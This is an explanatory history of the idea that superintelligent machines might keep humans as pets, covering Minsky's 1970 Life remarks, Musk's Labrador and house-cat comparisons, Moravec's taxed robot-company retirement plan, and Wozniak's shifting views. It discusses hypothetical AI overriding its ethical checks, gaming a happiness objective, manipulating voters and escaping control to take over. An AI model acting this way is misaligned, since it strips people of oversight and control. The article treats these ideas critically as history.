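# Would Superintelligent Machines Keep Humans as Pets? The Idea from Minsky and Moravec to Wozniak and Musk

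## The pet remark as a warning, from Minsky in 1970 to Musk in 2015

A superintelligence is a machine mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in 1965, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Luke Muehlhauser (2016) records in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Since 1970, people have suggested, usually as a dark joke, that if such machines took control, they might keep humans as pets.

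In the pet scenario, machines hold power over humans and choose to keep them alive and cared for. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, raised it as a warning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, forecast a comfortable retirement for humanity that commentators compared to life as a pet. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, decided in 2015 that being a family pet might be nice.

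A machine's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to bring about. A superintelligence would keep humans only if their welfare were part of its objective or if keeping them happened to serve that objective. Musk calls the objective the "utility function", a term from economics for a rule that scores every possible outcome so that a rational agent can pick the action with the best expected score.

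### Minsky in *Life* magazine

The pet line reached the public on 20 November 1970 in the American weekly *Life*, in Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Darrach had gone to the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI) in California to write about a robot called Shakey, whose name he spelled without the "e". It was a wheeled box with a camera on top and a computer in another room. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. It could plan a route and rearrange simple objects. Darrach saw this modest machine as the start of something enormous and asked researchers around the country where it would lead. The most alarming answers came from Minsky, then at MIT's Project MAC.

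The pet remark comes near the end of a fairly long argument that begins with people's dependence on computers. By 1970, Darrach wrote, American industry, the power and telephone networks, the airlines, the mail and the food supply all relied on computers, and disconnecting them would cause instant disorder. He expected fiscal planners to leave the economy to computers because it had grown too complicated for them, the Pentagon to hand over strategy because machines react faster, and diplomats to defer to simulations of the Soviet state. In this account, people give up decisions one at a time for ordinary reasons, without machines having to seize control.

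According to Minsky, nothing would then ensure that the machines took human interests into account unless people arranged it. He thought that would be hard, since people cannot even guarantee that their own decisions serve their own interests. A programmer could have the computer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably also write one that overrode the test. Darrach added that this need not involve "computer malice", only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints". The magazine's display text put the remark about malice in quotation marks, as though one of the scientists had said it, but in the article the words are Darrach's own.

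The Project MAC researchers reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one able to design and build a better computer, which could then do the same, with no obvious stopping point. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky said. People could try to monitor the machines, but Darrach reported that the larger computers of 1970 were already difficult to monitor.

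Darrach also asked why nobody would simply unplug the computer. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, so the United States would be at their mercy if it switched its system off. Neither reason requires the computer to resist. People could switch it off, but they would leave it on because switching it off would do them too much harm.

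Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that somebody had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything society could not live without. The pet remark describes what might happen otherwise, if a computer running the economy or the nuclear arsenal came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligation. "Once the computers got control," Minsky said, "we might never get it back." People would survive at the machines' sufferance, he said, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

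The remark describes becoming pets as the lucky outcome in a world where humans have already lost control for good. The article's next paragraph begins by supposing that "no such catastrophe" occurs, which confirms that the pets belong to the catastrophe. But *Life* also printed the last sentence by itself, in large type, without mentioning the loss of control or that humans would live on sufferance. A reader leafing through the magazine would have seen a quip about robots and pets, and the line has circulated in more or less that form since.

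### How far to trust the quotation

Anyone who quotes the pet line should know that the people Darrach wrote about were furious with him.

The trouble is with a different sentence, in which Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", so between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was a bit wishful, and many suggested fifteen years.

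Muehlhauser collected the objections while checking histories of the field to see how early forecasts had held up. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Pamela McCorduck's history says that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies". She quotes Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, who said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that the team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit, so they never demonstrated the robot for him. Yet Darrach's article opens with him following Shakey down a corridor and feeling gooseflesh.

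Some errors in Darrach's article can be shown without relying on witnesses. He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but by Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also seems to have overstated how much researchers agreed that human-level machines were coming, with fifteen years a common guess. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected such machines within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

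The denials that survive in detail are about the forecast, not the pet remark. McCorduck mentions a "long rebuttal" in which Minsky disowned "quotations attributed to him", and since she uses the plural, these could well have included the pet line. Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal by 2016 and listed its whereabouts among his open questions. Without it, nobody can say whether Minsky objected to the pet line or let it pass because it was roughly what he had said.

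The argument, at least, seems not to have been Darrach's invention. In a 1959 report, Good described machines designing better machines and called the result an "explosion". In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, mentioned machines getting smarter than people and taking over as a problem "often discussed", though he thought that bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", a similar prediction but with a much longer timescale than three to eight years. The reasoning in *Life* was therefore already circulating, and Minsky could plausibly have voiced it.

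The joke also sounds like Minsky. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's taste for "outrageous utterances". The associate told Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant a remark, and to leave it out unless he said it three times. That taste makes it more likely that Minsky said something about pets, but less likely that he meant it as a considered forecast. American Heritage credits him with a bleaker version from around 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". If that quote is genuine, Minsky was already making the joke when Darrach arrived. But it comes from a much later article, and its prediction about the machines is the opposite.

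The line is best treated as Darrach's report of Minsky, probably close to something he said, though Darrach may have sharpened it. The case for worrying about control does not depend on the exact wording. The attribution of "three to eight years" is more doubtful, and anyone who cites it as Minsky's forecast should mention that he denied it.

### Minsky's later view

Even in *Life*, Minsky's view of machines was mixed. He told Darrach that they had dehumanized people but could "rehumanize" them by taking over the dull work. He also said he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for much of the research, that "we are getting into very dangerous country". Yet he smiled and said "And why not?" when Darrach asked whether evolution in circuitry might have replaced evolution in protoplasm.

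Two decades later, Minsky spoke of smarter machines with more enthusiasm than warning. When Horgan asked him what would be left for scientists to do once they understood the mind, Minsky replied that machines would soon surpass people as scientists. Horgan objected that this would be machine science rather than human science, and Minsky called him a racist, apparently in earnest. He said humans were "dressed up chimpanzees" who ought to devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they are. The important thing, he said, was to grow and "not to remain in our own present stupid state".

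Minsky set out the same outlook in his 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" He answered yes and added that the robots would be humanity's children. The essay is largely about replacing the body, and eventually the brain, with better parts to live longer and think more. Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of posts about him, uses the essay's line "Such a future cannot be realized through biology" as a heading.

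On this view the pet scenario is much less threatening, because humans and machines merge. If people become the superior minds, or leave them behind as heirs, there is no separate species to keep as pets. But it is unclear what would happen to anyone who declined the upgrade. The problem raised in 1970 also remains, since a child can ignore its parents' wishes as thoroughly as a computer can override a test. When Discover interviewed Minsky still later, the magazine announced a plan for "superhuman robot servants". That plan puts humans back in charge, which returns to the *Life* article's question of how they would stay there.

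### Musk's Labrador

Musk made his version of the remark in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, broadcast in March 2015 as *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode of Tyson's radio show and podcast StarTalk. Musk recalls that as a student he picked out five things that would most affect humanity's future. He thought three of them were definitely good: the internet, sustainable energy and the spread of life beyond Earth. He did not include the fourth, artificial intelligence, among the good ones.

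By the time of the interview, Musk was "quite worried". He said a digital superintelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could keep reprogramming itself to be smarter, around the clock and on millions of computers. Minsky had described the same cycle of self-improvement, but on slower hardware. After that, Musk said, "that's all she wrote", and "we will be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky."

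The published transcript has no speaker labels, but Tyson seems to be the one who picks up the idea. He suggests that the machines will domesticate people until they are lap pets. They will keep the docile humans, get rid of the violent ones and breed from the docile. (The transcript has "read", an evident slip.) It is a joke, but it adds selective breeding, which was missing from Musk's Labrador comparison. Dogs are gentle companions because people spent a very long time choosing which dogs had puppies. An owner with that kind of power over humans could change what they are like, as well as how they live.

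Musk agreed that something strange might happen, then turned to what he considered the central issue, the machine's utility function, and asked, "What does it try to optimize?" If its makers chose human happiness, the machine might conclude that it should kill all the unhappy humans, since that would raise the average. Or it might decide that dopamine and serotonin cause happiness, capture everyone, and inject both chemicals straight into their brains. Both plans satisfy the instruction as written. The makers wanted people to have good lives, but a powerful enough machine could maximize the measure they gave it without achieving that.

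The second plan is nearly a pet scenario. The humans are alive, and the machine holds all the power and attends to them constantly because its makers told it to care about their happiness. An objective that mentions humans may therefore be enough to make a machine keep them, but still leave them in a state nobody would choose.

Bill Nye, the engineer and television presenter, was unimpressed. He was speaking in the studio after Tyson had played the recording, so Musk could not answer him. Nye pointed out that a fifth of the world's people had no electricity and would hardly notice if a superintelligence took over Chicago. He said that somebody is always "shoveling the coal", and asked what would happen if you unplugged the machine. Someone replied that it would not let you, perhaps because it had its own nuclear reactor. The answer was that a nuclear plant also needs people to run it. Nye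 thought it was "a solvable problem", and Tyson seemed more or less to agree.

Nye has a point that the dependence runs both ways. A machine that needs people to keep its power on has a practical reason to keep some of them around, and those people have some leverage. The point weakens as machines take over the running of power stations, and Nye gave no reason why they could not. More importantly, he was answering a claim about whether people would be able to pull the plug. Minsky's claim in 1970 was that they would not dare to, because doing so would also shut down the economy and the national defence. Nobody in the StarTalk studio discussed Minsky's concern.

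### What the press made of it

As with Minsky's remark, retellings tended to leave out the condition. The technology site Motherboard kept the sense of the Labrador sentence but changed the order of the conversation. In its account, Tyson asks whether the machines would domesticate people, and Musk replies with the Labrador. In the broadcast, Musk brings up the Labrador himself, as the fortunate result of a process that has already escaped control. The article also introduced the exchange as Musk's account of how AI could "end humanity", which is odd because humans kept as pets would still exist.

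Some other outlets made a worse mistake, printing "won't" where Musk had said "will", so that he appeared to hope people would be lucky enough to escape becoming Labradors. Musk meant the opposite, since becoming pets was the good outcome on his list and the others were bad. Headline writers turned his remark into a flat prediction that robots would make pets of everyone.

People who listened to the episode seem to have come away calmer. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Neil deGrasse Tyson interviews Elon Musk* found neither Tyson nor Nye particularly worried, and one commenter thought Musk was just saying "Be careful." Musk summed up his own view similarly, saying "we should exercise caution", and later in the episode he called himself "quite optimistic about the future".

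### From Labrador to house cat

Musk returned to the comparison in June 2016, at the Code Conference in California, with a different animal. He said that even if AI turned out to be benign, people would be so far below it in intelligence that they would be like house cats, and he did not like the idea. More importantly, his argument had changed. He now said people would be like pets even if the machine's objective had gone right, whereas in 2015 he had described becoming a pet as something that might happen, with luck, if the objective had gone wrong.

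That shift calls for a different remedy. Careful work on the utility function might stop a machine from drugging everyone, but it would not narrow the gap in intelligence, which was now the complaint. Musk proposed to narrow it by adding a layer of electronics to the human brain that would connect a person directly to computers. He called this a "neural lace", and Neuralink, the company he co-founded that year, set out to build brain implants. It put its first device into a human patient in January 2024. Minsky had reached much the same answer in 1994, with more enthusiasm and less anxiety, arguing that people who did not want to be the lesser creatures should change themselves.

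An implant probably could not do that. A faster connection lets a person send and receive more, but it does not by itself improve the person's own thinking, and the machine at the other end can keep improving. Musk has since also put some hope in a machine that would find humans interesting, which again depends on the machine's objective.

Both the 1970 and 2015 warnings include the words "if we're lucky", but people need luck for slightly different reasons. Minsky's computer starts with ethical instructions and writes its way around them, while Musk's carries out its instruction to the letter. A safeguard against the first failure, such as making the instructions impossible to rewrite, would make the second permanent. In both cases, human survival depends on an objective that nobody has managed to settle in advance, and if the machine keeps people, it will be for reasons they did not choose.

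## Moravec's plan for a retired humanity

Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to set the machines' objective in advance. He proposed that humans write the law into the motives of robot-run companies, tax those companies, and live comfortably on the proceeds. He expected this arrangement to last for a while and then fail, but he did not think its failure was anything to fear.

Moravec set out his view in three main texts. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that intelligent machines would take over from humanity. He worked out the economics of retirement in an essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993), and combined the two ideas in a second book, *Robot* (1999). A draft in between was never published. Easton (1997) recalls in *Moravec's Mind Age* that the publisher, Bantam, cancelled it after he had reviewed it for the science fiction magazine Analog.

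### The aged parents

Moravec expects intelligent robots to be humanity's children, inheriting people's skills, goals and values instead of their genes. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he calls them "ourselves in more potent form" and says he is less alarmed than many at the thought of robots displacing people altogether.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicts that humans "will benefit for a time" from the robots' labours, but that sooner or later the robots will seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Perrin (1988) quotes this sentence in *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, a review for the Washington Post. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec describes a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought genetic engineering would not help people keep up, because an improved human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

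In Moravec's 1988 account, the machines do not keep their human parents, who enjoy their children's work for a time and then disappear. A decade later, in the synopsis of *Robot*, he gave humans a more pleasant old age but the same end, writing that "we can probably arrange for a comfortable retirement before we fade away." He reasoned that because some grown children look after elderly parents, people might create "tame" superintelligences that would protect and support them "for a while", though the future would belong to the "wild" ones.

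### The timetable

Humanity can retire only once machines do all the work. In the 1993 essay, Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade. Robots of the 2000s would have about the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. Those of the 2010s would learn from experience, as mammals do. In the 2020s robots would rehearse their actions in an internal model of the world, and in the 2030s they would reason like people. He expected full retirement around 2050.

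Moravec had already revised these dates. In the preface to *Robot*, dated May 1998, he recalls arguing in 1978 that a crash programme might produce humanlike machines in as little as ten years. In 1988 he thought it would take forty years, and in 1998 he thought it would take another forty, though on a cheaper computer. He admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared, and guessed that his timescale was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

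By late 2026, progress seems to have followed a different order from the one Moravec predicted. AI programs prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while robots that could do household chores lag well behind. Moravec had explained in 1993 why reasoning is easier for a machine than seeing and grasping, but he still expected humanlike reasoning to come last in robots, because he thought it would build on their practical knowledge of the physical world.

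Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a profile published in Wired in October 1995, that Moravec considered his projection "at least 50 percent probable". It is unclear how much of the projection that figure covers. Moravec supported the projection by citing European unemployment, which he put at around 15 percent and expected never to fall again, so he may have been thinking mainly of the end of work rather than what came after.

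### A pension from birth

Moravec begins his economic argument by challenging the usual reassurance that displaced workers will find new jobs in services. If robots run the farms and factories and people earn their living by amusing one another, people still have to buy food and goods from the robot industries. Robots don't buy entertainment, so the money never comes back. In what Moravec calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

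Shareholders would still collect dividends without working, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate a small class of idle heirs. James Albus, a robotics manager at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could achieve a similar result through Social Security, the state pension. He expected the baby boomers' retirement to force the government to top up the pension fund from general taxes. Taxes on robot companies could then provide a growing share of the fund, and the government could keep lowering the retirement age until it reached birth.

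Moravec knew the money could go by other names, but he liked "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from around the same time, he said he saw no answer except redistribution, despite his "free-market reflexes".

In *Robot*, Moravec gives the tax a grimmer purpose, which is to keep robots from driving humans to extinction. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he wrote, northern mammals eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials in only a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, because competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Governments could prevent this, he thought, by taxing the industries and supporting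 people "in high style", "perhaps for a long while". Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reprinted this passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

To suggest how people might spend their time without work, Moravec pointed to hunter-gatherers, who in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon and spend the rest of the time with their children or resting. He also pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour had given citizens free health care and undemanding jobs, and most seemed content. The Gulf states are reasonable evidence that people can live with leisure, but poor evidence about whether they would stay in control, because the foreign workers there are not cleverer than the citizens and do not run the government's largest sources of revenue.

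### Laws inside the companies

Under the plan, humans would keep the vote and robots would never get it. Moravec calls the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". Voters' main job would be to make sure the robot industries kept paying their pensions. They would have some leverage, since a company has no legal right to life. It would fail without customers, and the state could dissolve it.

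The more important control would be built into the machines. Moravec imagined robot companies with immensely powerful modules for planning and much simpler ones for deciding which outcomes counted as good or bad. Humans would write the simpler modules, and so set each company's objective. They could encode the whole body of corporate law, including human rights, with weightings to settle conflicts. A company built this way would have "no desire to cheat" and would be happy to die rather than break the law.

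Moravec acknowledged that the companies might sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws", so people would need a period of tuning to make the companies follow the laws' intended spirit. Musk described the same failure with his happiness-maximizing machine. Tuning helps only if people can recognize a bad interpretation when a far more intelligent company presents it, and have the chance to correct it in time.

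Moravec also expected accidents and malice to produce the occasional rogue company. "Police" clauses in the built-in law would require lawful companies to act together against a rogue, by refusing it services or using force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and force any company that grew too large to split into competitors. People would rely on other superintelligences to defeat a rogue one, so most of them would have to stay loyal.

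Platt suggested that the system still looked unstable, because the police clauses were a second set of rules for dealing with robots that had broken the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people built it, and that crafting the machines and the laws that controlled them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". The comfortable retirement therefore depends on people getting a very hard piece of engineering right, probably with little chance to start over.

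### Who is in charge

In Moravec's plan, humans are formally the masters of willing robot servants. Humans own or tax the companies, write the laws and choose what to buy. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot, unlike a human slave, "can be constructed to enjoy the role".

But the companies would have to compete for customers, so they would study human psychology in increasing detail. Moravec expected them to manipulate people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers", as part of their job rather than out of rebellion. Yet these customers would also be the voters who set the companies' taxes and laws, and Moravec did not explain how they would keep their judgment independent. By this stage, humans would be in charge only in the sense that the companies worked to meet their needs.

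Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan only "within broad human bounds", because a person rebuilt as an expandable robot could be very dangerous. Anyone who wanted to exceed these limits would give up legal standing as a human, along with police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a homestead in space and complete freedom there. Moravec called such a person an Ex. Voters might allow an emigrant to leave a copy behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying".

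A company could become an Ex too. High taxes on dangerous work would push research divisions out to the asteroids, and if the parent company on Earth failed, its division would carry on without owners, customers or voters. The built-in laws would matter less as the division redesigned itself. This is a problem for the plan because humans are supposed to control companies partly through the threat of bankruptcy, and each bankruptcy might release what Moravec described to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

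### The end of the retirement

In the 1993 essay, Moravec describes the Exes trading, merging and eating one another across the solar system, but not conquering Earth. He warns that people who leave Earth too late may be eaten on arrival. He also suggests expanding the police clauses into a planetary defence.

Moravec was franker about what would come next on a mailing list that July. Robin Hanson, not yet an economist, had read the draft and suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions, a peaceful socialist Earth and a dog-eat-dog scramble in space, and had put them in different places. Moravec replied in the Extropians Digest (1993) that in the easiest future, the robots take over as soon as they can and "biology is a dead duck". His own plan "holds the fort a little longer", but Earth could defend itself only "temporarily".

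In 1995 Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would convert all the material around them into computers, outgrow the tame machines on Earth, and eventually want the planet as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

He still counted this as a happy ending, for two reasons. First, he expected the machines to be curious about where they came from. "We are their past," he said, and they would be interested in humans much as people are interested in the origins of life. Second, preserving humanity would take very little of their resources. With enough computing power, they could trace the movements of atoms backwards, work out everything that had ever happened, and re-create all of human civilization as a simulation. They would probably do this many times, so he thought it far more likely than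 not that people were already living in such a simulation.

Blair printed an excerpt from the unpublished draft in which an expanding bubble of machine thought swallows whole worlds and re-creates their inhabitants inside itself. The inhabitants may carry on "oblivious to their new status as simulations", safer than before because they are now valued parts of "powerful patrons". This is closer to the pet scenario than the pension is, since retired humans at least have a vote, while the simulated ones exist because something vastly more powerful finds them worth keeping.

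The mathematician Roger Penrose rejected the science behind this idea in his 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He called it "a total misconception" that computers could recover every detail of the past by running the equations of physics in reverse. He wrote that no increase in computer power would make this possible, and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to begin. This objection doesn't refute the argument from curiosity, since machines might still preserve living people or their records. But it makes the argument much weaker, because preservation may take more resources and machines could not recover anyone who has already died.

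People might not want even a perfect re-creation. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) observed that Moravec promised the individual immortality in exchange for the disappearance of humanity as a whole. Moravec rejected that description, telling Platt, "I don't consider it a demise." He argued that the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and that a new generation of children does not make its parents extinct.

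### Pets and pampered humans

Some of the terms now used to describe Moravec's plan for human retirement are not his. "Pampered humans" is from Platt, who writes of "Earth's retirement community of pampered humans" while explaining the danger from space, and does not attribute the words to Moravec.

The pet comparison is harder to trace to Moravec's own words. According to *Robots* (1999), a short notice of *Robot* in The Futurist, people may end up like "animals in a nature preserve--or pets, muses Moravec in his latest book". The word "muses" suggests that the thought is Moravec's, but the notice paraphrases him rather than quoting him. He does not use the word "pet" in his synopsis of the book, in the passage that Joy reprinted, or in the 1993 essay's account of retired life. He may well have used it somewhere in *Robot*, but quoting him on pets would require finding the sentence there.

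The comparisons that can be attributed to Moravec with certainty are of humans to aged parents, the idle rich, or toddlers. All of these are people, and the parents and the rich, unlike pets, once had some claim on whoever looks after them. The difference mattered to Moravec because he hoped the machines would treat humans well on the grounds that they descended from humanity.

### The critics

The harshest comment came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports this without giving Weizenbaum's reasons, so it is hard to assess. Moravec seems to have shrugged off such reactions. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, quotes Moravec's remark in *Robot* about the "angry few" reviewers who had used words like "horrific" and "immoral".

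Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's robot surgeon, not about the retirement. In Moravec's description, the surgeon moves a conscious patient's mind into a computer, removing the brain layer by layer. Penrose's main complaint was that Moravec failed to separate established science from wild speculation. He also thought Moravec had ignored the serious possibility that a computer could behave intelligently without being conscious, in which case people would be handing the planet to "insentient robots". This objection challenges the central point of Moravec's argument, because it is hard to take comfort in leaving the world to machines as our children if they cannot experience it.

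In *Robot*, Moravec answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think, following the form of a 1950 paper by Alan Turing. Easton took this as a reply to critics such as Penrose, though Moravec did not confront Penrose by name. Moravec partly accepted the charge of speculation, conceding in his synopsis that the tools for seeing into the far future are "totally inadequate".

Joy read *Robot* after a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil frightened him. Kurzweil's book quotes a long passage about intelligent machines and reveals only on the next page that its author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage, and he found Moravec's book "surprisingly supportive" of it.

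Kaczynski described two futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off would amount to suicide, much as Minsky had warned in 1970. In the other, a small human elite controls the machines and no longer needs other people's labour. If the elite is kind, it will meet everyone's physical needs, give them hobbies, and offer "treatment" to the dissatisfied. Kaczynski wrote that these people may be happy, but they will not be free and will have been "reduced to the status of domestic animals".

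Kaczynski's scenario differs from the pet scenario because the keepers of these domestic animals are human. It is also quite different from Moravec's plan, in which everyone has a vote and nobody needs treatment. Uncomfortably, though, both involve manipulating people. Moravec's companies steer people without their noticing, and his emigrants leave behind copies altered to be content with staying.

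Joy called the marsupial passage "a textbook dystopia", which is a little unfair, since his own excerpt shows that Moravec was describing what would happen without taxes. Joy's other objections are better. After a career of trying to make software reliable, he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. That is a problem for Moravec's plan, which depends on getting the built-in laws right. Joy also denied that the robots would be humanity's children "in any sense that we understand".

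Moravec partly answered that in the 1993 essay. He expected Exes to stay decent because a long-lived being benefits from a reputation for honesty, and superintelligences would remember how billions of others had behaved. But a good reputation helps only among parties that have something to offer one another, and humans on a pension would have very little. He also wrote in the essay that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" of what the Exes become. If so, the Exes will keep their parents' values only where those values help them compete.

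Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Moravec had said much the same when Platt asked him about people who did not want this future. "They'll get used to it!" he said, sounding a little impatient, and added that they should enjoy it because they would be so rich.

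## Wozniak's hope and whether a superintelligence would keep humans

In March 2015 Steve Wozniak described life under superintelligent machines as a threat, but by late June he was telling a conference that it would be good for people. He gave his reasons in a few offhand sentences, which touch on most of the arguments anyone has offered for expecting a superintelligence to keep humans at all.

### Gods, pets or ants

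In 2012 Wozniak was still joking about robots. McDonnell reports in the Wharton business school's magazine that Wozniak told a web conference robots would not be capable of world domination for at least another forty years. By March 2015 he sounded worried. "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," he told the Australian Financial Review, in an interview that Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* summarized. He thought machines might surpass human intellect in as little as thirty years and then "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. He did not know whether people would end up as gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". The thought of becoming a pet had made him decide to treat his own dog "really nice".

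Entis took the headline of *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'* from the same interview. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed Wozniak's support. In *Wozniak concerned about AI* (2015), Tegmark noted that Wozniak had long dismissed the idea of machines overtaking people within decades, but that recent progress had made him reconsider. That month Wozniak also told a trade show in Chicago that people could become the "family pet to the machines". DC Velocity reported the remark as a warning in *Wozniak voices concern over reach of artificial intelligence* (2015).

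By May he sounded more resigned. "The machines won 200 years ago," he said, according to MacDailyNews' *Woz* (2015). "We made them too important." In this version, people are already pets because they depend on machinery, even without a superintelligence.

Wozniak announced his change of mind in June at the Freescale Technology Forum, a chipmaker's conference in Austin, Texas. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, quotes him: "I got over my fear that we'd be replaced by computers." He said machines would be clever enough to know they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. He said they would also help people because "we're at least the gods originally". Griffin (2015), in *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*, reported his joke that he had been feeding his dog "filet steak and chicken every night because 'do unto others'".

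Wozniak's timetable changed along with his mood. In March he thought the takeover might be thirty years away, but in June he said it would be "hundreds of years down the stream" before machines even had the ability. Some of his comfort may have come from placing the takeover beyond his own lifetime.

Reporters focused mostly on Wozniak's reversal. Tech Monitor called it "something of a U-turn", and International Business Times UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* said he had "changed his tune", though it wrongly placed the Austin conference in Austria. Griffin's headline still described him as warning people. Neowin's *Apple co-founder* mistakenly attributed Musk's "pet Labradors" comparison to him.

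Wozniak has since said less about pets. In 2017 he told an audience in Seattle that machines able to run the world were probably "a couple hundred years" away, and that he worried about jobs rather than about machines as masters, according to GeekWire. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to pause work on large language models. Pringle (2023) reports in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I* that he signed mainly because people he trusted were signing, and that he feared criminals with AI more than AI itself. In October 2025 he went further and joined more than 800 public figures in demanding a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until, among other conditions, there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed "safely and controllably", according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*.

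*Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he's 'disappointed a lot' by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Wozniak hardly used AI and found its writing "too dry and too perfect". Asked in a CNN interview whether it would replace humans, he said he had seen no sign yet of a machine that "cares about things" or "wants to help others" (*'I am not a fan of AI'*, Tom's Guide, 2026). He has not taken back the Austin speech he gave eleven years earlier, but a machine would have to care about something to keep people out of respect for nature or for its makers.

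### Whether machines would need people

"If they're smarter than us then they'll realize they need us," Wozniak said in Austin, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will 'Treat Humans As Pets'* (2015). He did not say what they would need people for. The English writer Samuel Butler gave an answer in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand.

In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life evolving much faster than animals and plants. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection, because people built more of the machines that served them. He expected machines to become the superior race and man to become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and he thought people would probably be better off that way.

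Butler's reason was that machines and people would depend on each other. Machines would need people to feed and repair them, dispose of dead ones and, above all, build new ones, so they would look after people as farmers look after livestock. Butler even claimed that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away. The argument is weak even while the dependence lasts. A farmer who needs sheep will make sure there are always sheep, but the farmer's needs determine how they live and when they die.

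Butler also saw that the dependence might end once "the reproductive organs of the machines" had developed. He thought this remote but possible, because people were so keen to bring it about. He closes the letter, which is at least half a joke, by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon*, a writer complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be comfortable in it.

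Horses give some idea of what happens to animals when people no longer need their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and roughly 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as well as before, but tractors and trucks had become better at the work. Many of the remaining horses were kept by people who liked them.

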